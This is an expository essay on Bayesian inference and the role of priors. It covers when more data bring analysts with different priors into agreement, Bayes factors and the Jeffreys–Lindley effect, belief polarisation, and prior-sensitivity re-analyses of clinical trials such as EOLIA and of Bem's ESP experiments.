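Generalised Bayes replaces the likelihood with e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly a parameter value fits the data. Suppose five patients recover after 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30 days. With normal errors and a flat prior, the posterior for the typical time is centred on the mean, 10 days. If the loss is instead the sum of the absolute errors, the posterior peaks at the median, 5 days. Pier Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker argued in 2016 that this is a coherent way to update beliefs about whichever value has the lowest average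 loss. The prior can then be a belief about that value, so the claim that the posterior takes its meaning from the prior still partly holds.

But e^(−loss) is not the probability of the data, and it has no natural scale. If we record the same five times in hours instead of days, the absolute errors are 24 times as large and the posterior becomes far narrower. The analyst therefore has to choose a multiplier for the loss. If they choose it so that the intervals have good coverage, the posterior should be read as a tool, even if the prior was a sincere belief.

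The predictively oriented posterior, developed by Knoblauch and colleagues in 2025, departs further. The ordinary posterior minimises the average loss of the individual parameter values plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The new one keeps the penalty but replaces the average loss with the loss of the prediction averaged over those values. Suppose half of all hospitals have a recovery rate of 30% and half have 70%, each reports on ten patients, and the model wrongly assumes a single rate. With enough hospitals, the ordinary posterior becomes almost certain that the rate is 50%, though no hospital has that rate. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power only delays this. The predictively oriented posterior would put about half its weight near 30% and half near 70%.

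Those weights approximate the share of hospitals of each kind, not degrees of belief about one true rate. They get this meaning from the data and the way the method combines predictions. The prior only restrains them, and its influence fades as more hospitals are included.

The martingale posterior, a method that Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker published in 2023, requires no stated prior. The analyst chooses a rule for predicting the next patient from the earlier ones. A computer uses the rule to simulate the eleventh patient, adds the result to the data, simulates the twelfth, and continues until the proportion of recoveries stabilizes. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the long-run recovery rate. Under the rule, the expected prediction after one more patient must equal the current prediction.

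For our ten patients, predicting the next recovery with probability (y+1)/(n+2) reproduces the flat prior's Beta(8,4) posterior, and predicting with the observed proportion, y/n, reproduces the Beta(7,3) posterior that came from Beta(0,0). Both rules imply a prior, as de Finetti's theorem would lead us to expect, but other rules satisfy the requirement without matching any prior. The probability that the rate exceeds one half then expresses uncertainty about patients we haven't seen, assuming the rule predicts them well. We can test that assumption on each new patient, but we can learn almost nothing from one recovery rate about which prior we should have used for it.

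## When more data end the disagreement and when they do not

Data may never reveal which prior an analyst should have started from, but enough data can make the choice unimportant. Suppose 70% of patients keep recovering as the hospital treats more of them. The three analysts' posterior means are then:

| Recoveries | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,20) | Beta(2,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.450 |
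| 70 in 100 | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.695 |

After ten patients, the pessimist's estimate is the lowest. After 1,000, the Beta(20,20) analyst's estimate is the lowest, because that prior is equivalent to forty imagined patients and the pessimist's is equivalent to only ten. If the hospital only wants to know whether the rate exceeds one half, 100 patients are enough, since all three analysts are then more than 99.9% sure that it does.

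Subjective Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors make science a matter of opinion by arguing that initial differences matter only for a while, a reply described in Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2018). Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that the merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". This argument relies on theorems that hold only under certain conditions.

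### Stable estimation

Edwards, Lindman and Savage worked out when an analyst can safely use a flat prior in place of their real one. They called this stable estimation, and it has three conditions:

1. The data strongly favour some range of values, so that under a flat prior the posterior probability outside the range is tiny.
2. Within that range, the height of the real prior hardly changes.
3. Outside the range, the real prior is nowhere enormously higher than it is inside.

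Suppose a flat prior gives posterior odds of α that the value lies outside the range, and the real prior is nowhere more than K times as high as its lowest point inside the range. The real posterior odds that the value lies outside are then at most α × K. Inside the range, the posterior has almost the same shape as the likelihood. An analyst whose prior meets these conditions therefore does not need to specify it exactly.

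Our analysts do not meet these conditions, even with 1,000 patients. Under the flat prior, the recovery rate has less than one chance in 10,000 of lying outside the range 0.64 to 0.76. But the Beta(20,20) prior is 85 times as high at 0.64 as at 0.76, and the pessimist's prior is 14 times as high. The range narrows as data accumulate, but it would take more than seven million patients before the Beta(20,20) prior varied by only 5% across it.

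The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the analysts' estimates are close long before the conditions are met. At 1,000 patients they still disagree about the exact cure rate. The flat-prior analyst puts the probability that it exceeds 0.696 at about 60%, and the Beta(20,20) analyst puts it at about 40%. They agree that the treatment cures more than half of patients.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

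According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal curve as the number of observations n grows, and neither the centre nor the variance of that curve depends on the prior. The centre is the maximum likelihood estimate. The variance is 1/(n I(θ)), where θ is the true value and I(θ) is the Fisher information. For a recovery rate, this is θ(1−θ)/n. The theorem assumes that the model is correct and smooth, that it has a fixed number of parameters, and that the data can distinguish their values. The true value must not lie at the edge of the possible range, and the prior must be continuous and above zero at that value.

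"Approaches" here means that the total variation distance between the two distributions goes to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one statement. All analysts who meet the conditions therefore end up with nearly the same posterior, and their credible intervals nearly coincide with the usual confidence interval.

### Blackwell and Dubins

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions rather than parameters. Two people with different priors watch the same endless sequence of observations. Suppose that whenever the second person gives an event zero probability, the first does too, which means the first person's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's. Then the first person must assign probability one to the total variation distance between their predictions of the whole future going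 to zero as they see more observations.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives a proof that follows the ratio

Z = (first person's probability of the data so far) / (second person's probability of the data so far)

The second person's expected value for Z after the next observation equals its present value. A ratio with this property that cannot fall below zero must eventually settle down. The distance between the two people's predictions equals the average size of the further change the second person expects in Z, divided by 2Z. So once Z has settled, their predictions are almost the same. If the flat-prior analyst and the pessimist watch patients who recover 70% of the time, Z settles at about 91, because the flat prior is about 91 times as high at 0.7 as the pessimist's.

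The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that the analysts' predictions will come to agree with probability one, but that probability is calculated from their own priors. If the true recovery rate is exactly 0.7, both analysts' smooth priors gave that value zero probability. As QuantEcon points out, the theorem then does not apply, and their agreement follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem instead.

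### How fast, and on what

Neither theorem gives the number of observations needed for agreement. QuantEcon simulates two people who start with Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) priors on a coin's chance of heads, so their probabilities of heads on the first toss are 0.11 and 0.89. The true chance is 0.65. After 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss almost agree, but the distance between their posteriors is still 0.23. After n tosses this distance is roughly 5.85/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000.

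When the coin's chance of heads is drawn at random from the first person's prior, agreement takes even longer. The distance was below 0.30 in only 14% of the simulated sequences after 500 tosses, and in 68% after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than once in 250 tosses, which the second person had considered almost impossible.

The analysts can also agree on something false. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a correct model. Analysts who share a wrong model will usually converge on the parameter value that fits the data best, such as a single rate of 50% for hospitals whose real rates were 30% and 70%.

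### Values that a prior excludes

Cromwell's rule exists because data cannot give any probability to a value that the prior rules out, and a prior can rule out a whole range of values. Suppose an analyst is sure that a drug lowers blood pressure by more than 3 units and uses a flat prior above 3. The true fall is 2, and a huge trial measures it as 2 with a standard error of 0.1. The posterior is concentrated just above 3, with a mean of about 3.01. A larger trial would make the analyst even more certain that the fall is close to 3, which is wrong.

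In *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors*, a debate on the Error Statistics blog, a commenter named Matloff complained that Bayesians advertise that the prior's influence fades with more data without mentioning this exception. He added that one well-regarded Bayesian textbook is full of priors with such bounds. Others replied that a prior should exclude only values that the analyst's information guarantees are impossible. An analyst with any doubt can spread a small probability over the excluded values. In the blood pressure example, a probability of one in a million spread between 0 and 3 would be more than enough, because the data favour 2 over 3 by a factor of e^50.

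That solves the problem for a cutoff, but no prior can avoid zeros altogether. Suppose one doctor gives a probability of 0.3 to a recovery rate of exactly one half and spreads the other 0.7 evenly from 0 to 1. A second doctor spreads all of the probability evenly, which gives a rate of exactly one half a probability of zero. After 500 recoveries in 1,000 patients, the first doctor is 92% sure that the rate is exactly one half. The second still gives that rate a probability of zero, and no further data will change this.

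In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove a general law that covers such cases. One person's distribution can be absolutely continuous with respect to another's to some degree between 0 and 1. For the first doctor the degree is 0.7, so this doctor must assign probability 0.7 to the two coming to agree completely and probability 0.3 to the distance between them rising to its maximum of 1.

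They conclude that the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins assumes a great deal of agreement at the start. They argue that rational people need not give zero probability to the same events unless someone can explain which events those should be. This is a strong point against using the theorem to show that rational people must agree. The doctors' disagreement may matter little in practice, since both predict that about half of future patients will recover. It matters a lot if the question is whether the rate is exactly one half, the kind of question many statistical tests are used to answer.

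### Quantities the data cannot identify

Some data contain no information about the quantity of interest. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* gives the example of guessing a fair coin's denomination from the results of tosses. Heads and tails are equally likely whether the coin is a penny or a quarter, so the tosses leave every prior unchanged.

Bias in a study has the same effect. Suppose an enormous study without random assignment finds that patients who take a drug have blood pressure 8 units lower than patients who do not. Some of this may be the drug's effect and some may be bias, for example because healthier patients chose the drug. Extra patients make the total of 8 more precise, but cannot divide it between the two. If the effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the bias one with mean 0 and standard deviation ω, then with unlimited data the posterior mean of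 the effect is

8 × τ² / (τ² + ω²)

Two analysts have the same data and the same prior for the drug's effect (τ = 4), but different priors for the bias. One thinks the bias is small, uses ω = 1, and concludes that the effect is about 7.5, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 9.4. The other uses ω = 4 and concludes that the effect is 4, with an interval from −1.5 to 9.5. Their conclusions would not move any closer even if the study had a billion patients. A randomised trial would help, because it removes this source of bias.

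### Infinitely many unknowns

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true value as data accumulate, for every value outside a set to which the prior gives zero probability. With a few parameters and a sensible prior, this set rarely matters. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that it can contain important cases when a model has infinitely many parameters.

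Diaconis and Freedman studied how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. There are infinitely many possible shapes, and the analyst needs a prior over all of them. They used the Dirichlet process, a standard choice that spreads probability over shapes around a starting curve. They found that the posterior can settle on the wrong centre even though the prior does not exclude the true one.

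This happens because, when no two measurements are identical, the posterior for the centre behaves much as if the errors followed the starting curve. Suppose the starting curve is a Cauchy with scale 1, and the real errors cluster around −3 and +3 in equal numbers. A Cauchy curve fits these data best when its centre is near one of the clusters, about 2.8 above or below the true centre, and the posterior concentrates there. With a normal starting curve, the posterior would centre on the sample mean, which approaches the true centre. In this problem, the choice of starting curve may look harmless, but it can determine what an analyst believes even after unlimited data.

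### Belot's criticism

Belot's main objection is that Bayesians have to be too confident of reaching the truth. He imagines someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After each digit, this person guesses whether 1s make up half of the whole sequence in the long run. We can build a sequence that defeats any method of guessing:

1. Show 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on until the method guesses yes. If it never does, it fails on the sequence that continues this way for ever.
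2. Then show only 1s until the method guesses no. If it never does, it fails on the sequence that continues with 1s for ever.
3. Repeat both steps without end, so that the method keeps changing its mind.

Belot calls a method open-minded if further data could change its answer, whatever data it has received so far. He proves that the data sequences on which an open-minded method fails are typical, in a sense that mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Yet any Bayesian with an ordinary prior must assign zero probability to encountering such a sequence. Belot thinks a reasonable person would admit that the method might fail, and that Bayesianism is wrong to forbid this.

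A Bayesian can reply that this argument relies too heavily on the word "typical". In the same mathematical sense, sequences in which 1s make up half the terms in the long run are exceptional, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot accepts that people may question whether this sense of typicality is relevant. He also discusses two looser versions of the theory in which a person need not be certain of success. Brian Weatherson showed this for a person who holds a set of priors, and Adam Elga showed it for probabilities that obey a weaker rule of addition.

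The criticism does not affect our three analysts' estimates as long as they are right to treat patients as exchangeable, because anyone who treats them that way is already certain that the proportion of recoveries will approach a fixed value. It does weaken the claim that convergence makes the starting point harmless, because the certainty of convergence comes from the starting point. Belot also proves that, for this question, any method has a rival that succeeds on strictly more sequences, so a defender of the uniqueness thesis can't define the one rational method as the one that finds the truth on the most sequences.

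### Bayes factors

The prior fades much more slowly, if at all, when analysts compare hypotheses instead of estimating a quantity. They usually do this with a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses gave to the data. For a null hypothesis H₀ (such as "the drug has no effect") and an alternative H₁, it is

BF₀₁ = p(y | H₀) / p(y | H₁)

Multiplying the prior odds of H₀ by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If H₁ allows many values of θ, then

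p(y | H₁) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | H₁) dθ

Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) stress in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* that the marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood, weighted by the prior. Depending on the prior, it can fall anywhere between the likelihood's lowest and highest values. A prior that puts most of its weight on parameter values that fit the data badly lowers the average.

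Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* discusses an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. She tested practitioners of therapeutic touch, who say they can feel a human energy field. Each practitioner put both hands through a screen and guessed which one Emily was holding her hand above. They were right in 70 of 150 trials, slightly fewer than the 75 expected under the null hypothesis, which gives each guess a one-half chance of being correct.

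| Prior for the chance of a correct answer, if practitioners have some ability | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), any rate equally likely | 7.1 |
| Beta(10,10), only rates above one half | 5.0 |
| Beta(7,3), only rates above one half | 26.2 |

The third prior does worst because it is centred on success rates around 75%. Dividing one Bayes factor by another compares the two priors. The data were 5.3 times as probable under the second prior as under the third, so someone who had thought those two equally plausible would now give the second a probability of 84%. Data can therefore count against a subjective prior, but the Bayes factor between two smooth priors approaches a limit as data accumulate. Even unlimited data with a 70% recovery rate would favour the flat prior over the pessimist's by a factor of only about 91, the limit of Z given above.

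### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

Suppose a study's estimate is z standard errors from zero. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is exactly zero, and the alternative gives it a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of w standard errors. Under the null, z has a normal distribution with variance 1. Under the alternative, the variance of the true effect adds to that of the error, so z has variance 1 + w². Dividing one normal density by the other gives

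BF₀₁ = √(1 + w²) × exp(−(z²/2) × w²/(1 + w²))

For z = 1.96, which is just significant at the 5% level:

| Width of the prior, w | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null, if it began at one half | Estimate of the effect under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.94 |
| 100 | 14.7 | 94% | 1.96 |

As w grows, the exponential term levels off, while the square root in front of it keeps growing. Widening the prior from 10 to 100 therefore makes the Bayes factor almost ten times as large, though it barely changes the estimate. An analyst who chooses a very wide prior to avoid influencing the result ends up strongly favouring the null.

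The same thing happens when the study grows and the prior stays fixed. Suppose patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 units and the prior for the average effect has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The three rows of the table correspond to trials of 100, 10,000 and a million patients. In the largest trial, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 0.02 units. An estimate that small is unlikely if the drug has no effect, but far less likely if the drug typically changes the outcome by about 1 unit. A significance test therefore rejects the null while the Bayes factor supports it. This conflict is called the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

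Which method we should trust depends on whether an effect of exactly zero is a serious possibility. If it is, the Bayes factor gives a reasonable answer, because a real effect would probably have been larger. If every drug has some effect, however small, it is a mistake to give exactly zero a probability of one half. We should also justify the width of the prior using what we know about real effects. Researchers disagreed about this width in the dispute over experiments on extrasensory perception.

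More data only partly resolve the disagreement. If the true effect is not zero, the evidence against the null grows exponentially, and analysts with any of these priors will reject it. Their Bayes factors will still differ by a roughly constant factor, which can matter a great deal when the evidence is modest but doesn't once it is overwhelming.

A flat improper prior is even worse, because its arbitrary height c does not cancel here. With z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null is 0.058/c, so a height of 1 gives odds of 17 to 1 against the null and a height of 0.001 gives 58 to 1 in its favour. Neither the data nor the analyst's beliefs determine the height. Llorente and colleagues review several remedies, one of which is to use part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, then compare the hypotheses on the rest. The constant then cancels, but the analyst must decide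 how to split the data.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

The same evidence can fail to bring people's beliefs together, and it can also push them further apart. Suppose a journalist reports that a new drug is safe. A reliable journalist would report this with probability 0.9 if the drug is safe and 0.1 if it is not. An unreliable journalist, who tends to get things backwards, would report it with probability 0.3 if the drug is safe and 0.7 if it is not. Two readers accept all these figures but have different priors.

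| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the drug is safe | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prior probability that the journalist is reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this report if the drug is safe | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Probability of this report if it is not | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Posterior probability that the drug is safe | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The third row averages over the journalist's reliability, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 for the trusting reader. The report raises this reader's probability of safety from 0.6 to 0.89 and lowers the other reader's from 0.4 to 0.27. Each reader also becomes slightly surer of their opinion of the journalist.

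If the journalist wrote hundreds of independent reports about the drug, the readers would eventually agree. A reliable journalist would call a safe drug safe 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would call an unsafe drug safe 70% of the time, so a long record would distinguish the two cases. But suppose an unreliable journalist called a safe drug safe 10% of the time and an unsafe one safe 90% of the time. A reliable journalist covering a safe drug and an unreliable one covering an unsafe drug would then both call it safe 90% of the time, and no number of reports could distinguish them. The trusting reader's probability that the drug is safe would approach 0.93 and the suspicious reader's 0.07, and they would stay there until the readers had other evidence about the drug or the journalist.

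New evidence can even divide people who start in agreement. Nielsen and Stewart point out that dilation, which widened one person's set of probabilities in the example of the painted coin, can also separate two people. If one gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9, both give one half to the statement that the claim is true if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Once they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for that statement become 0.1 and 0.9.

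### Polarisation in psychology experiments

Psychologists used to treat divergence like this as a clear sign of irrationality. In an experiment published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards both groups held their original views more strongly.

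In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) examined when Bayes' theorem allows this. They assumed that two people agree on how the evidence depends on the unknown facts and differ only in their priors. If the evidence depends on the hypothesis alone, both people use the same likelihoods, so any evidence must move them in the same direction. If a second unknown also affects the evidence, as the journalist's reliability did, the evidence can move them in opposite directions.

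They offered two possible explanations of the death penalty results. In one, Alice puts the probability that the death penalty deters crime at 0.8, but the probability that most experts agree with her at only 0.2. She also believes studies get the right answer 90% of the time when the experts' consensus is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Conflicting studies are therefore more likely if the experts are wrong, in which case Alice thinks the death penalty probably does deter crime. Seeing such studies raises her probability from 0.8 to 0.88. Bob's priors are the reverse of hers, and his probability falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

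Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 study cannot rule out that its participants reasoned this way. To find out whether such divergence is rare, they generated random probabilities for the three simplest arrangements that allow it. Two simulated people diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of cases.

They then ran an experiment with 417 people. Each participant saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and received two conflicting test results. For some participants, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one, so by Bayes' theorem they should have become more confident in their first judgement. Others got results that should have made them less confident, and a control group got results that should have left their confidence unchanged.

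When Jern and colleagues also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the control group. In the second group, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. Without that question, the most common response in the first group was to become less certain, the opposite of what Bayes' theorem implied. Jern and colleagues call this qualified support, which seems fair because people's priors affected whether they became more or less certain, but many did not follow Bayes' theorem.

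*Rational Irrationality* later fitted Bayesian networks, the type of model that Jern and colleagues used, to experimental data on beliefs about climate change. It argues that the fitted models can help identify what contributes to polarisation. A good fit shows that some set of priors would make the participants' responses rational, but not that people hold those priors for good reasons.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks these explanations miss an important feature of polarisation, that people can often predict it. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he appeals to the rule, which Friedman and Shimony used against maximum entropy, that a coherent person cannot expect their probability to rise or fall on average. Before the journalist's report, the trusting reader expects to move to 0.89 with probability 0.57 and to 0.22 with probability 0.43, which averages to their current 0.6.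 The reader knows that the report will change their probability but expects no change on average.

Yet many people can predict which way their political opinions will shift, for example from the people they will spend time with. On standard assumptions such a person is irrational, whatever their priors. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to reject those assumptions to do so. A Bayesian who keeps them can accept that the same evidence may make two reasonable people disagree more, but not that either could have predicted which way their own opinion would shift.

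## How analysts' priors change conclusions in practice

The analysts with ten patients disagree because we gave them different priors. Real analysts' priors change a published conclusion only if the priors differ enough and the data are weak enough. Medical trials are a good place to check whether this happens, because doctors often hold strong and opposite opinions about a treatment before anyone tests it.

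### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, proposed standard priors for sceptics and enthusiasts. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and leaves a small probability, such as 5%, that the treatment works as well as the trial's designers hope. An enthusiastic prior is centred on the hoped-for effect and leaves a similarly small probability that the treatment does nothing or does harm.

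According to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a committee should stop a trial early for success when the data would convince a sceptic, and for failure when they would discourage an enthusiast.

The prior matters most when the data are analysed early. Suppose a company uses a flat prior and stops its trial when the probability of benefit just reaches 97.5%. A reviewer has a sceptical prior that carries as much information as the whole planned trial. The reviewer puts the probability of benefit at 92% if the company stops at the planned end, but at only 81% if it stops after a quarter of the patients, because the prior then carries four times as much information as the data. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) found that a sceptical reviewer sees a greater risk of a wrong conclusion as the number of interim analyses grows.

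Spiegelhalter and colleagues also used priors from experts. Before anyone saw results from a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer, researchers interviewed ten clinicians and physicists. On average, they wanted one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5% before they would recommend neutrons routinely. Their pooled opinion gave a 26% probability to a benefit that large and 28% to neutrons being worse than standard radiotherapy. Earlier randomised trials, which used different doses, pointed strongly against neutrons.

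When 59 patients in the new trial had died, the death rate under neutrons was about 1.5 times the rate under standard treatment. With the experts' opinion as the prior, the probability of a worthwhile benefit fell from 26% to 0.4%, and the probability that neutrons were worse rose from 28% to 79%. With a prior based on the earlier trials, neutrons were almost certainly worse. The monitoring committee endorsed the investigator's decision to stop recruiting, which both priors supported even though they favored different treatments. The prior based on the earlier trials also predicted the new results much better than the experts' prior did.

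### Priors as imagined events

Spiegelhalter and colleagues described the experts' opinion as equivalent to 48 deaths, 22 under neutrons and 26 under standard treatment. This conversion uses the prior's variance. When events are fairly rare and two groups of the same size have a and b events, the logarithm of a/b has a variance of about 1/a + 1/b, which is 4/m if m events divide evenly between the groups. A normal prior on that logarithm with variance v is therefore worth about 4/v events.

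Suppose a trial estimates that a drug multiplies the odds of death by 0.70, with a standard error of 0.20 on the log scale. A sceptic's prior is centred on an odds ratio of 1, with a 95% range from 0.71 to 1.41. An enthusiast's prior is centred on 0.70 and gives a 5% probability that the drug is useless or harmful.

| Prior | Imagined events | Odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability that the odds ratio is below 0.8 |
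|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) | 96% | 75% |
| Sceptical | 128 | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.11) | 88% | 31% |
| Enthusiastic | 85 | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.93) | 99% | 82% |

The trial's standard error corresponds to an average of about 50 deaths in each arm. The sceptic's prior has a variance of 0.031, which corresponds to 64 deaths in each arm, so the sceptic is claiming to have more information about this drug than the trial provides. Someone who thought of the prior only as "probably no effect, give or take 40%" might not have realised this, and might choose a weaker prior after seeing the count.

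All three analysts think the drug probably helps. They disagree about whether it cuts the odds of death by at least a fifth, the threshold assumed here for a worthwhile drug.

### The EOLIA trial

In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine outside the body adds oxygen to a patient's blood. In the EOLIA trial, 124 patients with very severe lung failure received ECMO early, and 125 others received ordinary ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue. After 60 days, 35% of the early ECMO group and 46% of the ventilation group had died. The trial stopped early for futility, and the investigators reported that early ECMO did not significantly reduce deaths (p = 0.09). One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than ECMO as a rescue, while another concluded that routine ECMO probably had some benefit.

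In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) re-analysed the results with a range of priors for the relative risk (the risk of death with early ECMO divided by the risk without it). They described each of four priors by an imagined trial that would justify it. They based others on three earlier studies, which they gave reduced weight because of weaknesses such as the lack of randomisation in two of them.

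| Prior | Evidence it stands for | Relative risk (95% credible interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability that ECMO cuts the risk by at least a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | almost none | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 60% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, risk cut by 33% | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 73% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, risk cut by 22% | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 61% |
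| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 39% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 18% |
| Earlier studies, full weight | three real studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 83% |
| Earlier studies, weight cut by half | the same | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) | 99% | 77% |
| Earlier studies, weight cut by 75% | the same | 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98) | 98% | 72% |

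Under every prior, early ECMO is likely to save some lives. If a hospital requires a 95% probability of benefit, the result meets that threshold under all but the two sceptical priors. The choice of prior matters much more for the size of the benefit. The probability that ECMO cuts the risk of death by at least a fifth ranges from 18% to 83% depending on the prior, so if a hospital needed a benefit that large to justify the cost, its decision would depend mostly on the prior.

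Goligher and colleagues considered the strongly sceptical prior the limit of reasonable doubt, because nobody had run a trial of that size in the modern era of ECMO. That limit is fair for doubts based on ECMO studies alone, but a doctor may also doubt ECMO because many other promising intensive care treatments have failed.

A later review, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objected that nobody had planned the re-analysis in advance, that repeatedly testing a hypothesis in different ways invites false positives, and that most of the priors were too flexible. Goligher and colleagues had already partly answered these objections. They tested the original hypothesis on the original outcome and argued that errors in a Bayesian analysis come from badly chosen priors, not repeated calculation. They conceded that it was too late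 to ask doctors for opinions that the trial had not influenced.

The objection about flexible priors is weak against the claim that ECMO helps at all, because the nearly flat prior already gave a 96% probability of benefit and the sceptical priors lowered it. The objection is stronger against claims about the size of the benefit.

### Changed verdicts

Re-analysis changed the conclusion more clearly for ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, the septic shock trial to which van Zwet and colleagues applied their Cochrane prior. The investigators had rejected the skin test, although 74 of 212 patients died with it and 92 of 212 without it. Spiegelhalter disagreed, putting the probability that the test reduces deaths at 97% with a flat prior and 92% with a sceptical one, though he did not call this a clear benefit.

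In *David Spiegelhalter's Gullible Skeptic*, the psychologists Wagenmakers and Gronau replied that this sceptic is not very sceptical. She is certain that the effect is not exactly zero, and she thinks the skin test is as likely to harm patients as to help them. A stronger sceptic would suspect that the test makes no difference. In their analysis, the data were 26 times as probable if the test helps as if it harms, but only 1.8 times as probable if it helps as if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought those last two possibilities equally likely would end up only 64% sure that the test helps.

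Spiegelhalter left an effect of exactly zero out of his prior on the grounds that every treatment must have some average effect, however small. Wagenmakers and Gronau answered that a null hypothesis that allows tiny effects usually gives almost the same Bayes factor. Their point matters if the skin test is expensive or hard to introduce, because a hospital then needs to know whether it does anything useful. If the two methods cost the same, the hospital only needs to know which is more likely to be better, and Spiegelhalter's 92% is enough for that.

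*Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes a re-analysis of 82 trials by Yarnell and colleagues. They counted a trial as positive if the treatment had a better than even chance of reaching the smallest benefit worth having. With sceptical priors, the verdict stayed the same in 73 trials. Seven of the 78 originally negative trials became positive, and two of the four originally positive ones became negative. With enthusiastic priors, 20 of the 78 negative trials became positive. These changes came partly from the priors and partly from Yarnell and colleagues accepting smaller benefits as worthwhile than the original investigators had planned for.

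The choice of prior can affect some conclusions from a set of trials more than others. *Efficacy of awake prone positioning in patients with covid-19* pooled trials in which patients lay face down while awake. The probability that this reduces the need for a breathing tube was 99% with a noninformative prior and 96% with a moderately sceptical one. The probability that it reduces deaths was 83% with a noninformative prior and 98% with an enthusiastic one.

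### Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture, and a computer chose the picture's position at random only after each guess. The students were right 53% of the time. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

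Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues re-analysed the experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP) with Bayes factors. Their null hypothesis was that the effect is exactly zero. Their alternative used a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, a common default, for the effect measured in standard deviations. Of the ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for ESP, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six were close to neutral.

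Bem, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied that nobody who believes in ESP expects effects as large as this prior allows. The prior gives a 57% probability to effects larger than 0.8 and 6% to effects larger than 10, while Bem's average effect was 0.22. They instead used a normal prior with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, and found combined odds of 13,669 to 1 in favour of ESP.

We can see how the priors differ by putting the normal prior and Bem's published test statistics into the formula for a Bayes factor:

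| Experiment | Participants | Bayes factor with the Cauchy prior | Bayes factor with the normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.6 for ESP | about 5 for ESP |
| Seventh | 200 | 7.6 against ESP | about 2 against ESP |
| Ninth | 50 | 5.9 for ESP | about 12 for ESP |

The data support ESP less under the Cauchy prior because, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, it puts more probability on large effects, which did not appear. The choice of prior changes the odds from a single experiment by a factor of two to four, and these differences compound over nine experiments.

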